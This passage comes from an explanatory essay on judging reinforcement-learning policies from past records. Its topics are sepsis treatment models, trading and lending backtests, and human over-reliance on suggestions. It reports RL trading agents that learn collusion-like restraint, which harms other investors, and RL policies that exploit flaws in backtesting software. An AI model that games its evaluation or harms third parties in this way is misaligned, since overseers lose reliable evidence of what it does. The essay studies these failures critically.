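Suppose the records cover 4,000 patients with five decisions each, and clinicians gave a drug with probability 0.3 at every decision. The new policy always gives it. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy at all five decisions is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, which leaves about 10 patients. Each of them has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3⁵, about 412, and the other 3,990 have a weight of zero. Suppose also that survival scores 100 and death scores −100, with no discounting. If eight of the ten survived, the weighted estimate is 60. One more death would lower it to 40. If all ten survived, the basic estimate would be about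 103, which is higher than the best possible score.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of information:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + w_N)² ÷ (w₁² + … + w_N²)

If ten of the 4,000 records have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the effective sample size is 10. The records therefore provide about as much information about this policy as ten patients who had actually been treated under it.

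Evaluating a policy that always recommends the same action for a given state discards most records, so the AI Clinician's developers scored a softened version. It takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other actions, which gives every record some weight. But in the example, softening raises the effective sample size only from about 10 to about 11, because a single disagreement between the clinician and the policy cuts a record's weight by a factor of 231.

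Real records can provide just as little evidence. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper and shares three authors with it. Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar policy on the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data received treatment that matched the policy throughout, and those patients had short stays. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

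The weights also depend on how likely clinicians were to choose the treatments they gave. Nobody records that probability, so it has to be estimated. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the evaluation is only as good as this reconstruction of the clinicians' behaviour policy. If the true probability for one of the matching patients was 0.25 at each step instead of 0.3, her weight should have been 1,024. The AI Clinician's developers repeated their evaluation with 500 different reconstructions. The cautious estimate for the model stayed above the optimistic estimate for clinicians in 66.4% of them, but the model's advantage was no longer clear in the remaining third or so.

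### Adding a predictive model

Doubly robust estimators try to get more out of thin data by combining the weights with a model that predicts rewards. For a single decision,

doubly robust estimate = average of { V̂(s) + w × [r − Q̂(s, a)] }

Here V̂(s) is the predicted reward if the patient is treated under the new policy, Q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the treatment the clinician chose, and r is the reward that followed. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which the formula uses to correct the prediction wherever the clinician acted as the policy would. For a sequence of decisions, the same correction is applied to each one, starting from the last, with r replaced by the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The result is right on average if either the predictions or the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' choices are right.

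When few records match the policy, they can do little to correct the model's predictions, so errors in the predictions pass into the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policy looked better than clinicians under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but not under a weighted estimator that used no predictive model. The predictions were implausibly good. With that study's discounting, a score of 50 meant that nobody died, and a score of 70 meant that nobody died and stays were less than half as long.

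The same check casts doubt on the AI Clinician's result. A record that runs the full 72 hours has 18 steps, so a survivor's reward of 100 is discounted to 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. The clinicians' score of 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 16%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The model's score of 84.5 corresponds to no deaths. Shorter records are discounted less, so the score could allow for some deaths, but even with no discounting the death rate would have to be below 8%. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality. An estimate that adjusting two existing treatments would prevent at least half of the deaths is therefore more likely to reflect a fault in the method than what would happen to patients.

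### Why giving no treatment scored so well

The developers had also scored a policy of never giving either drug. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They looked for the fault in the evaluation, since nobody thinks septic patients are generally better off untreated.

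Importance sampling can score a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and clinicians leave patients untreated mainly when they are not very ill. Patients who died despite intensive treatment get almost no weight in the policy's score, although they count fully against the clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues had seen this bias in their own data, where never treating scored best under one of the estimators. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which develops another sepsis model, omits statistical off-policy evaluation for this reason.

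Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited from the same bias, since hard cases may not lower a policy's score if it differs from the clinicians' decisions in them. The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that this bias explains their model's score. If it did, they reasoned, the model would mostly have recommended no treatment, whereas it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians did.

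That answer shows that the model did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but not that the score is sound. Any policy that departs from practice, in whichever direction, is scored on an unrepresentative group. The developers also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the suggested action more than 5% of the time. This is fair evidence, as they argued, that the model does not make outlandish suggestions. But 5% is a low threshold for evaluation, because if clinicians take each suggested action 5% of the time, only one record in 8,000 will match three suggestions in a row.

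They also defended the simulator by running 2.5 million virtual patients through it under the clinicians' policy. Of these, 22.47% died, against 22.5% in the data. This shows that the simulator can reproduce the past, but does not show whether it can predict the effect of treating the same patients differently.

Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the model with hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the rebuilt model recommended no treatment. The developers replied that this was a different model and a hand-picked case, in which the patient's own clinicians had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. The developers also had a good answer to the complaint that the reward ignored blood pressure. Survival is what matters to patients, and treatments that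 improve short-term measures such as blood pressure have sometimes worsened it.

The four-hour steps are harder to defend. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the algorithm could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it. The developers acknowledged that four-hour steps are coarse and called them an initial compromise with the available data.

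The grouping of patient data into states is another weak point. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering from a different random start, again with 100 groups, the new policy agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend on the clustering's random starting point.

By March 2019 the developers were describing the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. The claim that it outperforms clinicians is no longer current. Work on the system continued, with tests for hazardous suggestions and an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) report the experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* and mention that a prospective evaluation was under way.

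### Lower mortality among patients treated "as the model advised"

The developers' other claim did not rely on importance weights. In the data from other hospitals, clinicians gave a vasopressor dose very close to the model's suggestion 58% of the time, and a similar volume of fluid 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest when clinicians' doses matched the model's, and rose as the difference grew in either direction. On a graph, this relationship is U-shaped with the model's dose at the bottom, which looks like strong evidence that the model is right.

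A treatment with no effect can produce the same pattern. Suppose 10% of 1,000 mildly ill patients and 50% of 1,000 severely ill patients will die whatever dose they receive. A model recommends a low dose for everyone, while clinicians give a low dose to 90% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones.

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as the model advised | 900 | 200 | 190 | 17% |
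| Treated differently | 100 | 800 | 410 | 46% |

Following the model appears to cut mortality by more than half, although the dose does not affect any patient's survival. The whole difference in mortality comes from confounding by severity.

Gottesman and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem by drawing the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Both produced the U shape, and for vasopressors their curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. The way researchers group doses into bins makes this worse. A few patients receive very large doses, and compared with these, the median dose in every bin but the top one is close to zero, so most policies look much like no treatment on the graph.

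The AI Clinician's developers later pointed out another flaw in their graph. The graph averages the dose difference over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing patients of equal severity. In the invented example, this removes the false benefit, since mortality is 10% in both mild groups and 50% in both severe ones. The comparison works only if the records capture severity as clinicians perceived it. A physician may raise the dose because the patient's skin has turned mottled or the patient looks worse than an hour ago, and the records may not include either sign.

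Hidden severity also distorts importance weights. Suppose half the patients in a state look worse to the clinicians, but the records do not show it. At each of five steps, clinicians give the drug to 50% of the worse-looking patients and 10% of the better-looking ones, so the records show a probability of 0.3 for everyone. Importance weighting will then score a policy of always giving the drug almost entirely on patients who looked worse, and a policy of never giving it on a group in which 95% looked better. More records would make both estimates more precise but would not reduce their bias.

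Using several estimators doesn't solve the problem, because they all rely on the assumption that the recorded state fully describes the patient. Zhao recommends treating their agreement as a diagnostic check while keeping their shared assumptions in mind. He adds that cautious algorithms such as conservative Q-learning limit extrapolation beyond the data but cannot identify a causal effect that the data don't determine.

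### OVISS: a narrower question with better data

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) avoided several of these weaknesses. It studied patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first-choice drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if the response is poor, but give little detail on when to do so. Each hour, the model recommended only whether to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or when to stop.

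The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. The researchers trained and tuned the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, held back another 628 from the same hospitals, and used 10,217 patients from the other 227 hospitals for external validation. They followed each patient in hourly steps for up to 120 hours after shock began. The hourly reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a chemical sign of poor circulation), the norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure, each weighted by a coefficient fixed in advance.

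This reward gives the algorithm more frequent feedback than survival alone, which makes learning easier. But vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets clinicians use less norepinephrine, so starting it can earn reward even if the patient's chance of survival stays the same.

In the external data, the model recommended vasopressin for far more patients than received it, and generally at an earlier stage of illness. Except in the first row, the figures below are medians at the start of treatment.

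| | Clinicians' practice | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The difference in timing looks small because the two columns describe different groups of patients. The larger change is that most patients who never received vasopressin would have received it under the rule. Among the 2,362 patients who received it from clinicians and would also have received it under the rule, the starting hour was the same for only 338 (14%).

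The weighted importance sampling estimate was 31 reward points higher for the rule than for clinicians' practice, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. The estimates for the separate parts of the reward, including mortality, were also better for the rule. Among the 628 held-back Californian patients, the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129, which is too wide to support any conclusion. Reward points are not a count of lives saved. The intervals account for chance variation between patients, but not for the possibility that an important factor is missing from the records.

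Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore also compared deaths directly. They recorded whether the clinician had followed the rule's advice each hour, and weighted the data to balance recorded differences between patients as those changed over time. When care agreed with the rule, the odds ratio was 0.81 for death in hospital (interval 0.73 to 0.91) and 0.47 for needing a kidney machine. Use of mechanical ventilation did not differ. The researchers suggest that vasopressin may help the kidneys by raising filtration pressure. But halving the odds would be a very large effect for the timing of one drug, and the groups may still have differed in ways the weighting missed.

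The odds of death were higher when patients' treatment matched any of three simpler rules, such as starting treatment when lactate exceeds 4. All three rules call for starting only after a sign of serious or prolonged shock, so the severity of the patients' illness could explain the higher odds as easily as the rules themselves.

### How far the checks on OVISS go

The researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

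E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds roughly to a risk ratio of √0.81, or 0.90. Its reciprocal is 1.11, which gives the reported E-value of 1.46. A factor that made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely, and was linked to survival just as strongly, could account for the result. The upper end of the interval gives an E-value of 1.27, so a weaker factor would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

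The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, for instance by draining an abscess. A team that does this early may also start vasopressin early. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a marker of closer attention to the patient. When they added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics to the analysis of the Pennsylvania data, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, the value for no effect.

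Two falsification tests were used to check for associations that should not exist. One tested whether patients treated according to the rule were more likely to die in odd-numbered than in even-numbered time blocks, and found no clear difference (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test could detect some errors in how the analysis handled time, but it could hardly detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die in odd and even blocks alike.

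The other test replaced the model's rule with one that started vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Agreement with this rule was not linked to mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more informative because, if early vasopressin were only a marker of better hospitals, agreement with the two-hour rule might also be linked to lower mortality. But the test assumes that starting at two hours has no effect itself. If it harms some patients, that harm could cancel out a false benefit.

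The sensitivity analyses gave mixed results. Results were similar to the main analysis among patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin, including when it did so within 48 hours. They were neutral among patients for whom the model advised against the drug and among those whose clinicians had started it within 12 hours. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The association with mortality was also no longer statistically significant when the model used two-hour time steps or when every part of the reward had the same weight.

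The apparent reduction in deaths depended on the length of a step and the weights in the reward, both of which researchers choose. This does not prove that the benefit is false, because two-hour steps, for example, blur the timing that the model is supposed to improve. Zhao argues that studies should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result rather than a minor check.

### How others have read the result

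OVISS makes a reasonable case for a trial, but some accounts claim more than it shows. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, calls it a prospective validation study, although every patient's treatment was over before the model made a recommendation. A CHEST Physician headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents an association as an effect. Natalie Achamallah, the specialist interviewed in the article, said that OVISS does not show RL making these decisions better than clinicians. But she took it as confirmation that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, a causal claim that the study also cannot establish.

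Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes a study by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients with septic shock, which used two of the same databases. After adjustment for severity, mortality had no significant link with the time from the onset of shock to the first vasopressin, but it was linked to the norepinephrine dose at that moment. Compared with patients who were receiving 9 µg of norepinephrine a minute when they started vasopressin, those receiving 28 µg had nearly twice the odds of death, and those receiving 72 µg had nearly four times the odds.

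The study did not test the OVISS rule, which adjusts the timing to each patient's condition instead of favouring speed for everyone. Its finding on norepinephrine fits the rule's tendency to start at a lower dose, but it fits equally well with Rimawi's preferred explanation, that patients on less norepinephrine were less ill and more likely to survive anyway. Randomly assigning similar patients to treatment under the rule or to usual care would distinguish between the two explanations, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

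## Can a backtest show that a trading, portfolio or lending policy is safe?

Patient records show only how people fared on the treatment they received, so developers need importance weights to estimate how another policy would have done. Market records, by contrast, include a share's noon price whether or not a particular trader bought it, so a developer can calculate what almost any small trade would have earned. Results also come faster, since a share sale ends the same day, whereas the AI Clinician's reward depended on survival for 90 days. But a large order moves the price and leads rivals to adjust, and a profitable pattern may vanish once enough firms trade on it. Lending records, like patient records, have missing outcomes, because a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan.

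### Three tasks and what their rewards leave out

For splitting a large order, Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, add current and past prices and the trader's own past trades to the basic state of time and unsold shares. The action is again the number of shares to sell, and the reward depends only on the cash received, so a policy that maximises it minimises

shortfall = starting price × shares − cash received

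In the simulated market, each share sold lowers the price of everything sold in the same period by 0.002 and all later prices by 0.001. Suppose a lone trader has 100 shares, priced at 10, to sell within ten periods. If the trader sells them all at once, the price falls to 9.80 and the sale raises 20 less than the shares' starting value of 1,000. Selling ten in each period reduces this shortfall to 6.5, of which 2 comes from the immediate effect and 4.5 from the lasting one.

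This reward ignores variance, so a schedule that costs 6.5 every day scores the same as one that averages 6.5 but occasionally costs far more. The model also fixes how far each share moves the price, but a human trader would worry about liquidity, especially about buyers withdrawing just before the deadline.

For a portfolio policy, the state usually describes current holdings and recent prices, the action is a new set of holdings, and the reward is the return, often with a deduction for volatility. Hedging is a variant in which a bank trades to offset its exposure from options it has sold. The RL policy in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trades both the underlying asset and options, and its trading costs count directly against its profit.

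Such a reward can miss rare losses. Suppose a policy sells insurance against market crashes, gaining 1 unit in 99 months out of 100 and losing 120 units in the other, for an average loss of 0.21 units a month. A five-year backtest has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of containing no crash. It would then show 60 equal gains and no volatility, so deducting for volatility would not change the reward. The reward also does not reflect when a client needs the money, for example to buy a house next spring.

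*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) treats loan pricing as a sequence of decisions that a model can learn to make from past records. Typically, the state describes the applicant and the loan, the action is the interest rate, and the reward is the lender's profit. The lender makes the same profit whether a borrower repays comfortably or by borrowing elsewhere, but a conscientious loan officer would treat those two customers differently.

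### How a backtest goes wrong

A backtest leaks when the policy uses information that nobody had at the time. An obvious example is a trade at 10 a.m. based on that day's closing price. Subtler leaks come from using accounts that a company corrected months later, or from testing only on companies still listed today, which leaves out those that went bankrupt. RL makes such errors more dangerous because the algorithm searches for whatever raises the reward. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that RL policies can exploit flaws in the backtesting software or its cost model, then fail badly on new data.

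Trading costs can change which policy looks best. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) compared RL algorithms under a simple cost model and under one in which larger trades move the price further. In stock trading, switching to the realistic model lowered the PPO algorithm's return on test data from 34% to 25% and raised the TD3 algorithm's from 24% to 30%. An untuned version of TD3 cut its daily trading costs from $200,000 to $8,000 because it learned to replace 1% of its holdings a day instead of 19%. In the hedging study, the RL policy's cost savings over standard hedging rules were negligible when trading was cheap, but it consistently beat those rules once options cost 5% to trade.

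Many published tests don't include realistic trading costs. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for portfolio agents that use language models rather than RL, found that most earlier benchmarks of such agents ignored these costs or charged a flat commission. It checked its assumptions about commissions and spreads against trades a live broker had carried out.

The same strategy can produce materially different results in different backtesting programs, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026). *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (2025) reproduced an earlier RL trading benchmark with comparable results, but found that the benchmark added up returns instead of compounding them. Under that method, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% counts as breaking even, although the investor has lost a quarter of her money. The replication kept this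 convention for consistency, so it confirms that other researchers can repeat the calculation, but not that an investor would have earned the stated return.

Replaying recorded prices also leaves out the policy's own effect on them. If the recorded price stayed at 10 all day, a simple replay would give a shortfall of zero both for selling 100 shares at once and for selling them in ten parts. The true costs in the example were 20 and 6.5, so the backtest would miss the difference. Better replays include fees and the queue of waiting orders. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for trading agents in general that includes both, but acknowledges that the benchmark does not model how other traders would respond.

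Markets also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. A model trained on US data from 2010 to 2020 would have had almost no examples of high inflation, even with millions of trades in the data. Testing on a later period than the training data is a sensible safeguard. It weakens each time the developer adjusts the policy in response to the result and retests it on the same data, because those data have then influenced the choice of policy.

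### The best of a hundred strategies with no skill

The usual measure of a trading strategy is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above that of cash divided by its volatility. An annual ratio of 1 means that the expected gain over cash in a year equals the typical size of the year's swings. A strategy with no skill can still have a high ratio by luck. Over 252 trading days, its average daily return above cash varies around zero with a standard deviation of daily volatility ÷ √252. Annualising the daily ratio multiplies it by √252, so the annual ratio measured over one year behaves like a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

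A developer who tries N such strategies and keeps the best one is reporting the highest of N draws. If the strategies are independent, its expected value is approximately

expected best = 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of the draws below it, and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies this is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. Most investors would consider a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 excellent, and here it comes from a hundred strategies that are all worthless. With more years of data, the expected best falls in proportion to the square root of their number.

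| Strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio by luck, one year | Best Sharpe ratio by luck, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

An RL developer who tests five algorithms with five reward settings and four random starting points has already run a hundred trials. Medical developers also pick the best of many versions, with the AI Clinician chosen from 500 and GLUCOSE from 200.

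*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes how to calculate the minimum length of a backtest. A test of 100 useless strategies needs about 6.4 years of data to keep the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one at or below 1. Weak strategies need far more data even when no selection is involved. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that it takes 43 years of data to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from noise with 99.9% confidence.

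The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects a result for the number of trials behind it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula:

DSR = Φ{ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √[1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4] }

SR is the observed daily Sharpe ratio, T the number of days, and Φ the share of a bell curve below a given point. SR₀ is the hurdle, the daily ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would reach on average. It equals the expected best from the previous formula multiplied by √[(1 + SR²/2) ÷ (T − 1)]. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis how often extreme ones occur. The result is the chance that a strategy no better than the hurdle would have shown a ratio below the observed one.

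Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 after one year, and its returns follow a bell curve. Its daily ratio is 3 ÷ √252, or 0.189, and the hurdle is 0.161. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 67%, below the 95% that researchers usually require. If the developer had reported the strategy as her only attempt, the hurdle would have been zero and the result 99.8%.

The correction therefore depends on an honest count of trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded 545, which set the hurdle at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26 over 139 test days, or about 4.1 annualised. None of its strategies came close. The hurdle may be too strict, because the formula assumes independent trials and most of those recorded measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. Similarly, a hundred near-copies of one RL policy count as fewer than a hundred independent trials.

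The formula also does not correct for leakage or missing costs. It can penalise a strategy that makes small gains and occasional large losses, but only if some of those losses are in the data, so the crash insurer with 60 gains in a row would pass.

### The loans that nobody made

A lender's records show whether a loan was repaid only for applicants who were approved and accepted the loan. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the data. A loan officer spoke to each of them and approved 600, of whom 5% defaulted. Of the 400 she declined, 20% would have defaulted, but nobody can observe that. Each loan earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if not.

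The approved loans earned 6.5 each on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60). A model trained on them would predict the same profit from the other 400 applicants, who have the same description, and a backtest using that prediction would show an extra profit of 2,600 from approving them. Those loans would actually lose 4 each, or 1,600 in total. The officer had noticed something in conversation that the data do not include, much as a physician sees signs of severity missing from the chart.

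A backtest is therefore much more reliable for a policy that would lend to fewer people than for one that would lend to more. If the new policy approves only some of the 600 borrowers, the lender has their repayment records. If it approves anyone else, the estimate depends on an assumption about whether people who never received a loan would have repaid one. Importance weighting can't fix this where the lender has a firm cut-off, because no one below it was approved and there are no repayment records to reweight.

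In loan pricing, past records also provide no direct evidence of whether a borrower who repaid at 8% interest would have accepted a loan at 14%, or repaid it. Some customers would refuse the higher rate, and those who accept may be the ones with no better offer. The default rate could therefore rise both because the loan is harder to repay and because a different group of borrowers takes it.

Lenders can fill some of these gaps by experiment, which intensive care units can rarely do. In the example, approving 100 of the declined applicants at random would cost the lender about 400 and would reveal the higher default rate before the lender lost 1,600. But about 20 of those people would default on a loan the officer had thought unwise, so the experiment would also harm borrowers.

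Some institutions have used policies learned from records for related tasks. The credit-pricing paper cites a constrained form of offline RL that New York State's tax department adopted to collect debts, with expected savings of $100 million over three years. The developers estimated that figure, so it is no stronger as evidence than the forecasts above until someone compares it with actual collections.

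### Agents that learn not to compete

Every test so far examines one policy at a time. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several RL traders learning in the same market. In each period, two traders know the true value of an asset and choose how much to buy or sell. A market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders, which also includes random "noise" trades. Other investors respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value.

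Both traders learned action values by Q-learning. The state consisted of the previous price, the previous asset value and the current asset value. The action was one of 15 order sizes, and the reward was the trader's own profit, (value − price) × quantity. The traders could not communicate, and neither their code nor their rewards referred to the other trader.

A large order earns more per period but moves the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. Two competitors therefore trade more than would be best for them jointly. A cartel would trade less and, in this kind of market, earn about an eighth more than competitors do. Across 1,000 simulations with little noise, the RL traders closed about 75% of the gap between competitive and cartel profits, and earned about 10% more than competitors would. The investors who did not follow the news bore nearly all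 the cost. Prices also became less informative, and a trade of a given size moved prices more.

When there was little noise, the traders seemed to enforce this restraint. When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order, both traded aggressively in the next period and lost money, a pattern that economists interpret as punishment. When the researchers removed the previous price from the state, so that neither trader could detect a deviation, the extra profit disappeared.

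With a lot of noise, profits were again above the competitive level, but the rival no longer reacted to a deviation. The high profits came from a bias in learning. If a large order coincides with an unlucky price movement, the algorithm sharply lowers its estimate of that order's value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the movement is lucky, the algorithm repeats the order and soon corrects its estimate. As a result, both traders drift towards small orders.

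A backtest of either policy alone would show modest orders and a steady profit. A trader reviewing the suggestions one by one would see cautious advice and have little reason to reject it.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers say is absent. This is a fair point about the word and perhaps legal liability, but the other investors in the simulation lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

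Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, doubted that firms would train algorithms for so long, or that market conditions would stay the same while they did. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one trade a second is between 3 and about 8,500 years of stock-market hours. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train in simulators, where periods pass quickly. But a firm's simulator contains its own model of its rivals, not the algorithms it will eventually face.

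Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested how much this matters in a simulated market where two sellers set prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, stopped the learning, and then matched agents from different pairs. Prices had risen 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level in the original pairs, but only 13% of the way in the new ones. They also found that rivals cut their prices after a forced price increase as well as after a forced cut. The best possible deviation would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, so although high prices were a robust result, the price cuts that supposedly punished cheating did not make it unprofitable.

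Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, examined a trading market closer to the original. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader to deviate in the copy, and compared the rival's behaviour in the two versions. At ordinary noise levels, their Q-learners closed 86% of the gap to cartel trading, but the rival never reacted to the deviation, which was profitable. Even a trader designed to count only current-period rewards, which later punishment cannot deter, held back. This supports the learning-bias explanation but doesn't refute the punishment result, because their market lacks investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues found no punishment where such investors were scarce.

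The clearest evidence of punishment in trading is Koulouris and Campajola's order-splitting study. They trained ten pairs of agents, each agent with 100 shares to sell over ten periods. All ten pairs achieved lower costs than the competitive benchmark. When the researchers forced one agent to make the first trade of a profitable deviation, the other sold faster in periods two to five. This lowered the price while the deviator still had shares to sell, so it lost more than it had gained by deviating. Training took 400,000 periods per agent, far fewer than in the earlier simulations, which weakens Yang's objection. However, the researchers set random price movements almost to zero, so a rival's trades were much easier to detect than in a real market.

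The agents' trading costs also depend on what they can observe. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, found that agents stayed close to the competitive benchmark when they saw only the current state. When they could also use recent prices and their own past trades, their costs fell below the benchmark more often and for longer. A developer might add that history simply to improve the policy's performance.

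All this evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein (2026), one of the original researchers, told a European Central Bank forum that data limitations make it hard to study such behaviour in real markets. He also reported newer simulations in which agents that plan ahead create price bubbles and then sell together. Caps on order size and emergency shutdown controls might limit that kind of trading, but they would not catch the behaviour in the original study, where agents caused harm by trading too little.

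## How does over-reliance on suggestions arise?

If a policy has a fault that neither patient records nor a backtest revealed, the professional who sees its suggestions is the last person who can stop it. She has to notice when a suggestion is worse than her own judgement and be willing to refuse it. Research on why people fail to do this predates RL advice and mostly concerns other tools. Of the experiments below, only one used suggestions from an RL model, and none took place in finance.

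### How far people move towards advice

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards a suggestion. If a physician plans to give 4 units of insulin, sees a suggestion of 8 and gives 6, her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the suggestion, 1 if she adopted it, and −0.25 if she reacted against it and gave 3 units. The measure is undefined when the suggestion equals her first estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between the two, which is zero. It therefore leaves out the cases in which a model trained to agree with her does so.

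A high weight is not an error by itself, because good advice deserves a high weight. Suppose the physician's errors and the model's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The weight that makes her final estimate most accurate on average is

best weight = V_own ÷ (V_own + V_model)

where V is the variance of each one's errors. If the two are equally accurate, she should move halfway. If the model's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, and moving only halfway is under-reliance.

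People tend to move less than halfway from their initial judgement towards the advice they receive. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 in one study of algorithmic advice, and 0.54 among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. The last figure shows that the practitioners took the AI seriously, but whether they over-relied on it depends on how accurate it was compared with them.

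### When following advice helps

For a decision with a right and a wrong answer, advice can change the result only where the model and the professional disagree:

change in correct decisions = (cases where only the model is right × share adopted) − (cases where only the professional is right × share adopted)

In an invented example, a physician makes 1,000 decisions with a model's suggestions. In 90 of them only the model is right, and she adopts its suggestion 70% of the time, which corrects 63 decisions. In another 60 only she is right, but she follows the model 40% of the time, which introduces 24 errors. Her patients are better off overall because she makes 39 more correct decisions than she would have made alone, even though she over-relied on the model in 24 cases.

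Now suppose the developer trains the model to agree with physicians. The model alone is right in 30 cases, and the physician alone in 20. The model's bad suggestions also look more like her own practice, so she adopts 70% of them, the same share as of the good ones. The net gain is 30 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.7 = 7. If she had still rejected 60% of the bad suggestions, the gain would have been 13. Most of the drop from 39 comes from fewer disagreements, and the rest from her failure to tell good suggestions from bad. Harmful adoptions also fall, from 24 to 14, so a developer who counted only those would prefer the less useful model.

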